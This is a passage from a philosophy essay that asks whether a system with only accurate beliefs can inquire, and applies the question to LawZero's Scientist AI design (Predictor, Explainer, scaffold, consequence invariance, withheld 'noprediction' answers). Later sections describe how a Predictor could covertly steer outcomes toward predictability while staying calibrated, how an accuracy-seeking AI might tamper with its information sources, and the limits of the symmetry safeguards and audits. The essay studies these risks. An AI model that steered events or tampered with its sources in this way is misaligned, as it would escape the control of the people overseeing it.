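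0.55 × (0.82 × 0.18) + 0.45 × (0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 0.13.

The test would therefore cut the expected error roughly in half. A bare believer could work all of this out from its credences. It could also compare this test with others. For example, a test that is positive with probability 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B would reduce the expected error only to about 0.247, so it would hardly be worth running.

But none of this tells the system to *run* the better test. Suppose it follows the norm of having whichever credences are expected to be most accurate on its current evidence. If its credence in A were x, the expected inaccuracy would be

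0.5(1 − x)² + 0.5x²,

which is lowest when x = 0.5. Raising the credence to 0.7, for example, would increase the expected inaccuracy to 0.29. So the system already complies perfectly. Knowing that a test is available gives it no reason to change its credence, since the average of the two possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, is also 0.5.

Traditional evidentialists would also find nothing to criticise, because a credence of 0.5 fits the evidence. They evaluate only how doxastic states relate to the evidence, as McWilliams notes in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*.

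A system that aims to *become* more accurate has a reason to run the test, as long as it doesn't take too many resources. A system without this aim could have all the same numbers above and no reason to run it. Falbo would call the reason practical and Friedman would call it epistemic, but on either view it depends on an aim that the credences don't provide. Good's theorem about free information doesn't provide one either, because it concerns decisions, and a system that only forms beliefs has no decisions to make.

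If the norm of accuracy covered a system's future credences as well as its present ones, it would call for the test. But the norm would then apply to what the system does as well as what it believes, and it could require Carr's biologist to burn her ecosystem. A system that followed this norm would act to improve its future beliefs, so it would have an aim and wouldn't be a bare believer.

### A state that directs a search

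Perhaps a system doesn't need much more than accurate beliefs to inquire. Rosa describes a simple medical program that receives the query "?D(a)", meaning "Does patient a have disease D?". It searches its stored information for premises from which it can deduce an answer. If it finds none, it adds the unanswered query to its model of the world. Rosa would say that the program is now uncertain whether the patient has the disease, and that this uncertainty is an attitude to a question. Rosa sets aside whether the program is conscious or has a mind.

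This kind of uncertainty may not be enough for inquiry. Rosa allows that someone can be uncertain without being curious, and Friedman distinguishes interrogative attitudes from other attitudes to questions, such as understanding them. If the program stores the query and never uses it again, the query doesn't direct any search. But suppose the stored query makes the program check each new laboratory result, request a blood test that would help decide between the two answers, and stop once it has an answer. The program then has a state that is about a question, directs a search, and ends when the search succeeds.

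It is hard to see what more Friedman could require. She thinks very simple creatures inquire, which is one reason she doesn't make the inquiring attitude too sophisticated. A philosopher who thinks curiosity must be felt, or must be a full-fledged desire, could still deny that the program is curious, but would find it harder to explain how very simple creatures can inquire. The standard also excludes some systems that respond to their surroundings, such as a thermostat, because the state that controls its heating makes it warm the room rather than find anything out.

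Rosa adds that a network's output counts as uncertainty only if the larger system treats it that way. Suppose a network is 85 percent confident of something, but the surrounding program treats anything above 80 percent as true and draws further conclusions from it. Rosa thinks it is simpler to say that this system isn't uncertain than to say that it is uncertain and ignores its uncertainty. Similarly, a network that gives A a credence of 0.5 may have no open question, but a program around it could run the best available test whenever a credence was between 0.2 and 0.8. The combined system would then have a state that directs a search, even though the network was unchanged.

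This functional reply is compatible with the argument, because the combined system has more than accurate beliefs. But it suggests that a system with only accurate beliefs could become an inquirer with very little added, perhaps a few lines of code.

### Do language models have questions?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, desires or goals. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that models such as ChatGPT are complete cognitive agents and can have aims and goals. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard argues that contemporary AI models lack both agency and curiosity, which Brainard understands as a motivation to pursue epistemic goods. If Cappelen and Dever are right, language models may well have what the second premise requires, whereas on Brainard's view they at least don't have it in the form of curiosity. Neither side has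 to reject the third premise, because they disagree about whether language models are bare believers, not about whether a bare believer could inquire.

We can't settle this dispute from a model's training alone. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against a "redescription fallacy", the inference that because models are initially trained to predict text, predicting text is all they do. The training objective shapes a system but doesn't fully describe what the system does. By the same reasoning, we can't assume that a system trained only to be accurate is a bare believer. It might have developed states that direct a search because those states made it more accurate.

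The questions models ask are also weak evidence that they inquire. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, studied four sets of conversations between people and language models. They define "model curiosity" as asking questions that bring out gaps in knowledge, assumptions and alternatives. Between 17 and 28 percent of the models' questions did this, and users tended to give more exploratory replies to those questions. But a good teacher asks such questions when she already knows the answers, so they don't show that the model has a question open.

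A more informative test would be to look for an internal state that represents an unanswered question, remove it, and see whether the model stops searching. Millière and Buckner describe a similar experiment on grammar, in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

### Answering someone else's question

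A system that never comes up with its own questions might still inquire when someone else asks it one. People often inquire into questions that others give them, as a student does with an exam problem or a detective does with an assigned case. Winokur (2025), in *Inquiring for yourself for others*, distinguishes skills of asking questions, such as noticing that a step in one's reasoning needs evidence, from skills of answering them, such as recognising evidence and judging whether there is enough of it. Winokur counts both as skills of inquiry, so a system that was good only at answering would have a substantial part of what makes a good inquirer.

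But not every answer involves inquiry. A woman can tell you her name without looking into anything, but if you ask her for the fortieth prime number, she will probably have to count through the primes until she reaches 173. She is inquiring, even though the question was yours and she needs no new evidence. The same can be true of Rosa's medical program, because the query directs a search while the program works out whether the patient has the disease. During the search, Rosa would describe the program as explicitly uncertain, although it implicitly has an answer because its stored information already settles the matter.

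The most serious difficulty in applying the argument to a real system is that a system with limited time and memory can't store the answer to every hard question. It has to work some answers out, and it may have to decide which calculation to do next and when to stop. If a state that directs a search is enough for having a question open, such a system may open and close many questions while forming accurate beliefs. Paulson's example avoids this difficulty because it doesn't say how the supercomputer finds the truths it sends. The third premise still seems true, because a system could have all its answers stored in advance and look them up without searching for anything. So accurate beliefs aren't enough for inquiry, but a system that has them about difficult subjects has probably either inquired or received the results of someone else's inquiry.

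The answer also depends on which question the system is inquiring into. Suppose someone asks it whether theory A or theory B is true, and after a long calculation it returns a credence of 0.5 and stops. It has inquired into what the current evidence supports, but it has done little to find out which theory is true, since that would require running the test. A system that only answered questions from the evidence it had could be excellent at working out what that evidence supports without ever looking for more.

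### Inquiring as part of a group

Both individuals and groups can inquire. Friedman mentions the police and the US Food and Drug Administration, though she leaves group inquiry aside. Her example of the guilty Morse shows that someone can take part in a group's inquiry without inquiring himself, since he belongs to the police force that is looking for the killer.

A bare believer could contribute to an inquiry in a similar way. Suppose the researchers in a laboratory want to know whether theory A or theory B is true. They ask the system how likely each theory is, and how likely a test is to come out positive if each theory is true. They conclude from its answers that the test is worth running, and they run it. The result is positive, and the system now gives A a credence of 0.82. The laboratory has inquired with a great deal of help from the system, but the researchers had the question and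 decided what to do about it.

It is less clear whether the system is a member of the group or one of its instruments. Unlike a microscope, it weighs evidence. But Daniel Friedman's *Zetetic rights and wrong(ing)s* (2025) argues that participants in group inquiry have special rights, including rights to aid, to freedom from interference and to influence over the course of the inquiry. These rights protect interests that people have as inquirers, and a bare believer doesn't seem to have any such interests. In this respect it is more like an instrument, because switching it off halfway through the experiment would interfere with the researchers' inquiry but not with any inquiry of its own.

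The same division of labour could exist inside a single machine. One part could keep a list of open questions and choose which tests to run, while another part only returned credences. By the functional standard, the whole machine would inquire, but the part that returned credences might not. So before asking whether an artificial system inquires, we need to say what the system includes. An engineer could make a system that only forms beliefs part of an inquiring system by connecting it to a program that chose questions and ran tests, without changing any of its beliefs.

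## What this means for Scientist AI, a proposed AI without goals

Scientist AI is a design for an AI system that would do little more than form accurate beliefs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed it because they think highly capable AI systems with goals of their own could escape human control. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. The system is meant to understand the world as well as a scientist does but have no preferences about what happens in it. Scientists also inquire, however, and if inquiry requires curiosity or an intention to find something out, it isn't obvious that a system can be like a scientist and have no goals.

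### From the 2025 proposal to the July 2026 paper

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divided Scientist AI into two parts. A "world model" generates theories that could explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. The inference machine takes a context X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. It averages the predictions of all the theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable.

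Two papers kept this division but renamed the parts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) called the part that returns probabilities the "estimator" and paired it with a "generator" that proposes hypotheses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) called the two parts the Predictor and the Explainer. Suppose someone asks the Predictor whether a mathematical conjecture is true. It can answer at once, as a person might go with a hunch. Or the Explainer can suggest the steps of a possible proof, and the Predictor can estimate how likely each step is to be correct and base its answer on those estimates.

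To keep the Predictor from believing whatever people write, its designers would record most text in the training data as something that someone said at a certain time and place. For example, the data would record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is true even though his claim is false. The Predictor has to explain why people make the claims they do, and one possible explanation is that a claim is true.

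The designers also don't want the Predictor to influence the events it predicts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. He makes his prediction come true, much as Carr's biologist would by burning her ecosystem. To avoid rewarding this, the designers would train the Predictor only on how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, never on what happened after someone used its answers. They call this "consequence invariance". The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

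In the July design, ordinary code called the "scaffold" surrounds the Predictor. The scaffold sends queries to the Predictor, can use tools such as a search engine, and selects which answers to release. If the system needs any agency, the designers want it to be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

### Three pillars of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues say agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. A goal-directed agent prefers one outcome to another even if nothing else distinguishes them, and so "breaks an a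 priori symmetry".

A chess engine has a goal in this sense, since it would rather win than lose. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs isn't goal-directed if its training only fits its probabilities to the data. If its makers artificially gave cats twice the weight of dogs, the program would have a preference.

LawZero wants Scientist AI to be highly intelligent but have few affordances and very little goal-directedness. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues argued that removing any one of these three properties would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They restrict two in case one restriction fails.

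They also argued that an agent needs a lasting internal state to keep track of its goal. The Predictor therefore has no memory of earlier queries, and it gives the same answer if it receives the same query twice. Because it can't carry a question from one query to the next, it can't conduct a long inquiry alone, like that of Friedman's walker, who wondered about the names of boats one week and looked up the answer the next. A person or some other part of the system would have to keep track of the question.

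### What the Predictor can't do alone

The designers, Fornasiere and colleagues, write that the estimator alone lacks many abilities that scientific inquiry requires. It can't generate hypotheses, probe explanations, "come up with insightful questions" or recognise meaningless ones. The generator is meant to make up for this. But the whole system still runs no experiments and has no desire for new understanding beyond what it can work out from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, it "rests in that ambiguity" and averages their predictions instead of looking for a test that would tell them apart. For example, if one theory gives a treatment an 80 percent chance of working and the other gives it 40 percent, the system answers 60 percent.

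Averaging is a sensible way to avoid overconfidence. If only one of two equally good theories predicts that an action will cause a disaster, the system shouldn't pick the other and call the action safe. Averaging is also the right policy for someone who has to answer now. But it doesn't bring anyone closer to knowing which theory is true, and a scientist who cared about the question would usually want to test the theories.

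In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares the system to a theoretical scientist who plans no experiments, though he adds that people could later use it to plan them. LawZero says that the Predictor is "not really a scientist" but more like a network of theories that people can query. Its reason is that human scientists have biases and loyalties, and a faithful copy of one would have agency that its makers couldn't control. A simpler reason not to call the Predictor a scientist is that scientists have questions and the Predictor doesn't.

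The March paper also describes the target of training as an idealised scientist who "cares only to understand the world". This doesn't fit the rest of the design, because someone who cared only about understanding the world would want to run the test. The paper's other comparison, with the laws of physics, works better because those laws don't care about anything, including understanding.

### Designing experiments without an agent

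In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which scientists collect data, form theories, design experiments to tell the theories apart, and collect new data. They think Scientist AI could still do much of this while people run the experiments. They would train a separate neural network, the "experiment generator", to propose experiments. It would more often propose those that were more likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true.

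To estimate this reduction without running anything, they would use the system's own predictions:

1. An early version of the experiment generator proposes an experiment.
2. The system picks a relevant theory at random, with more probable theories coming up more often.
3. It assumes that the theory is true and picks a result that the experiment might then have.

After many repetitions, a second network can learn to estimate how much each experiment would reveal, usually measured as information gain in bits. An experiment on two equally likely theories can yield at most one bit. The better of the previous section's two tests of theories A and B yields about 0.40 bits, and the worse about 0.007. A generator that proposed tests in proportion to their information gain would propose the better one more than fifty times as often as the worse one.

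Information gain about theories also seems to be a better guide than overall accuracy, which led Carr's biologist to burn her ecosystem. The ash would look much the same whichever theory was true, so burning the ecosystem would reveal very little about which theory to accept. But an informative experiment can still be harmful, as many experiments on people would be, so the proposal would have Scientist AI screen the experiments for danger.

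Information gain doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking. Recording the position of every pebble on a beach could yield millions of bits, while finding out whether a drug works yields at most one bit. Someone has to decide that the drug matters more. Fornasiere and colleagues seem to accept this, since they write that human interests rightly shape which questions scientists ask, but they aren't sure that an AI can be trusted to choose those questions yet.

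### Where the questions come from

In the simplest case, the questions come from the user. A doctor wants to know whether a treatment will help a patient, so she asks the Predictor and decides whether the answer is good enough. The open question is hers, and the Predictor doesn't need to want to know anything. The March paper suggests letting members of the public ask only factual questions, and none about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

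The generator could also ask some of the questions. The July paper's Explainer starts from a query someone else supplied, but it suggests other claims that bear on the answer, and each raises a smaller question. When working on a conjecture, for example, the system may have to consider whether a certain lemma is true. This is similar to working out the fortieth prime number for someone who asked for it.

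Whether this counts as having a question open depends on how the search works. By the functional standard from the previous section, the system would need a state that represents the question, directs the search and ends when the search succeeds. A routine that always considered ten sets of claims and averaged the results wouldn't clearly meet this standard, because it would stop after ten regardless of what it had found. A routine that kept suggesting claims until the estimate stabilized would come closer.

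The scaffold is the easiest place to put a lasting question. Its code could store a list of unanswered questions, choose one, search for evidence and cross the question off when the Predictor became confident enough. The July paper allows something more limited. The scaffold may use tools to reduce the error in the answer to the *current* query, which is a way of pursuing a question that someone else has chosen.

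| Part | What it does with a question | Could it keep the question open? |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asks it and decides when the answer is good enough | Yes |
| Predictor | Returns the probability of a possible answer | No, because it keeps nothing from one query to the next |
| Generator or Explainer | Suggests hypotheses and smaller questions that bear on it | Perhaps, while the system works on the query |
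| Scaffold | Gathers information and decides what to release | Yes, if its code stores the question and acts on it |

### Why "no prediction" isn't suspended judgment

Scientist AI doesn't always answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would. The system then estimates that releasing this number has a 30 percent chance of causing harm, so the scaffold withholds it and returns "noprediction".

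The July paper states the rule in terms of log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least some threshold. Suppose the chance of harm is 30 percent if the scaffold releases the answer and 1 percent if it doesn't. The increase is then

ln(0.3 / 0.7) − ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75,

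and the scaffold would withhold the answer if the threshold were 1, for instance.

The system has an estimate about the toxin and is withholding it, so it hasn't suspended judgment. It would have just as much reason to withhold the estimate if it were 99.9 percent. Similarly, a person who refuses to reveal a friend's secret isn't undecided about what the secret is. McGrath's juror holds off on judging because better evidence is on its way, whereas the scaffold withholds a judgment that the Predictor has already made. By contrast, if someone asks whether a fair coin under a referee's hand landed heads, the system can answer 0.5, although many people would suspend judgment.

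The July paper also describes a classifier that returns "True" when a probability is close to 1, "False" when it is close to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. "Unknown" is closer to suspended judgment, but it only means that the probability is somewhere in the middle. The classifier would probably return "False" for a lottery ticket with one chance in 10,000, though the ticket's owner may still be waiting for the result. Bengio adds that the system may even answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer. He thinks that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers but couldn't be sure that "unknown" meant it was ignorant.

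Bengio and colleagues also recommend that the system abstain in safety-critical cases when its estimates are very uncertain. If it used "noprediction" for this too, a user wouldn't know whether to look for more evidence or stop asking. Queries with impossible conditions are another problem because they have no definite answer. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, which is 0/0 if X is impossible. The 2025 proposal would have the system reject such queries, which is more like Rosa's rejection of a question than like suspended judgment. Separate outputs for these cases would help an honest inquirer, but a would-be poisoner could also learn from them that a recipe was worth pursuing.

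### Would wanting an answer count as a goal?

Suppose the designers gave the system a desire to know which of theories A and B is true. It wouldn't prefer A to B, just as the birdwatcher who counts herons doesn't prefer nine to four, so in this respect the desire doesn't break any symmetry. But the system would prefer finding out to not finding out. If finding out took an experiment, the system would therefore prefer a world in which the experiment happened, all else being equal. This is a preference about the environment, so it counts as a goal under LawZero's definition.

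The case is less clear if the system could find the answer just by thinking. Its preferred outcome would then be a change in itself, and the definition mentions only the environment. A desire to finish a calculation might not count as a goal, although it would start to look like one if the system wanted more computers to finish the calculation.

LawZero's researchers have good reason to worry about an AI that desires answers. In their 2025 proposal, they warn that an AI that aimed to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable, and that an AI that designs experiments might tamper with its sources of information.

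An example in the July paper suggests that such a desire could be hard to detect. A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. The released prediction affects the counter, so if the Predictor gives "up" a probability of 0.7, the counter goes up with probability 0.7. The Predictor could therefore steer the counter while always giving correct probabilities. The formal version of consequence invariance limits this by requiring the Predictor to treat mirror-image situations alike. If it gives "up" a probability of 0.7 when the counter is at −3, it must give "down" a probability of 0.7 when the counter is at +3, so it can't push the counter towards +10 from every position.

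But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry doesn't stop a Predictor from pushing the counter towards 0 from both sides. Keeping the counter near 0 would make its position easier to predict, so a system that wanted accurate answers, and didn't care whether the counter was high or low, could steer it without favouring either direction. They also forbid any training signal that rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so training shouldn't teach it to steer. But a test that looked only for a preference for one answer over another might miss a system that wanted to know the answer, whatever it was.

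Bengio suggests another way to measure agency, by how unlikely a system would be to achieve its goal by acting at random. In the board game Go, if a player must find a hundred good moves and only one move in a hundred is good at each turn, the chance of doing so at random is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a researcher on a hard inquiry who must choose well at twenty steps, when one option in ten is good at each step, would have only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of succeeding by luck. By this measure, a system that could reliably carry out long investigations would have a good deal of agency, even if it had no preference about what it found.

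### Can it compete with systems that investigate?

The July paper considers the objection that, to be competitive, AI systems will have to ask targeted questions, run experiments and adapt to the results. It replies that the part that acts can be separate from the part that has to be honest. People or the scaffold can search and experiment, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities.

This reply shows that the system as a whole can gather evidence, but not that it will be as good at choosing what to investigate.

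The experiment generator in the 2025 proposal might make up some of the difference, but it is only a plan. It depends on methods for generating theories. Bengio and colleagues noted at the time that researchers had tried these methods only on fairly short theories in particular fields and had yet to show that they would work on a larger scale. Choosing experiments well matters most where they are slow and expensive, as they often are in medicine, one of the fields in which LawZero hopes for discoveries (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

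Another worry is that the Predictor might develop goals by accident. The July paper tries to show that a dangerous Predictor is unlikely. Consider groups of possible Predictors that fit the training target about equally well. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and let C be the most by which training could multiply that fraction. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

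If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in 1,000. The authors argue that R is tiny because causing a disaster would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. But they admit they can't directly calculate either number in practice, so the strength of the result depends on these arguments.

Even if the argument succeeds, the Predictor might do more than form beliefs. It might learn to direct small, harmless searches while working out an answer. Such a Predictor wouldn't be dangerous in the paper's sense, and the theorem doesn't rule it out. This may not matter for LawZero's purposes, because LawZero aims to prevent disasters rather than inquiry.

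When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned the risk that the meanings of the system's statements could drift. He has arguments that they won't but can't completely rule it out. Drift would be worse for an inquirer than an ordinary mistake, because she could ask one question and get a well-calibrated answer to another, and the probability alone wouldn't reveal the error. Bengio suggests testing whether the system uses words as an ordinary language model does. Another audience member asked how a system could judge harm without knowing about human values. He replied that people should decide what counts as harmful, ideally through a democratic process, and the Predictor would then estimate how likely an action was to cause harm by their definition.

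### Instrument, partner or agent

The Predictor on its own is best seen as an instrument, like the bare believer that helped the laboratory in the previous section. Fornasiere and colleagues call the system they want to build a "disinterested witness", and the term fits because a witness can answer every question a lawyer asks without taking part in the investigation.

Scientist AI is less like an instrument once its generator is included, because a microscope doesn't propose theories about what is on the slide or suggest what to look at next. If a research group relied on Scientist AI for its hypotheses and for most of its ideas for experiments, it would be odd to credit the whole inquiry to the people who approved them. It seems more accurate to say that the group and the system inquire together, with the system supplying much of the skill and the people supplying the interest in an answer.

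The system can take part in the inquiry even though it has no stake in it and wouldn't mind if everyone gave up. As in the case of the guilty Morse, a member of a group can take part in its inquiry without sharing its aim. But being *part* of a joint inquirer isn't the same as being an inquirer. If the people lost interest, nobody would be inquiring, even if the system could still produce hypotheses.

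This changes if a scaffold chooses its own questions, picks the most informative tests, runs them and keeps going until it has answers. It then has the Predictor's intelligence, some affordances and a preference for finding things out, so all three of LawZero's pillars are present again, though perhaps only to a small degree. A scaffold that only listed suggested experiments for people to read would have few affordances, whereas one that controlled a laboratory would have many.

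In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't, and they require the scaffold to choose by explicit criteria that people have audited. LawZero says its safety case doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor, which it is now researching. It has proposed a way to keep agency out of the part that judges what is true, but it hasn't shown that an AI can do all the work of a scientist without agency. The proposal is useful even if the scaffold has goals, because a scaffold with the goal of running an experiment would still have to consult a Predictor that didn't share that goal.

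How much an audit would achieve depends on how the scaffold chooses its questions. If a line of code tells the scaffold to run the most informative test below a certain level of risk, an auditor can read that line. But the experiment generator in the 2025 proposal is a neural network, and reading the rule its designers used to train it wouldn't show exactly what it had learned. The auditor would have to study the experiments the network proposed, including those it proposed when its sources of information were easy to tamper with.
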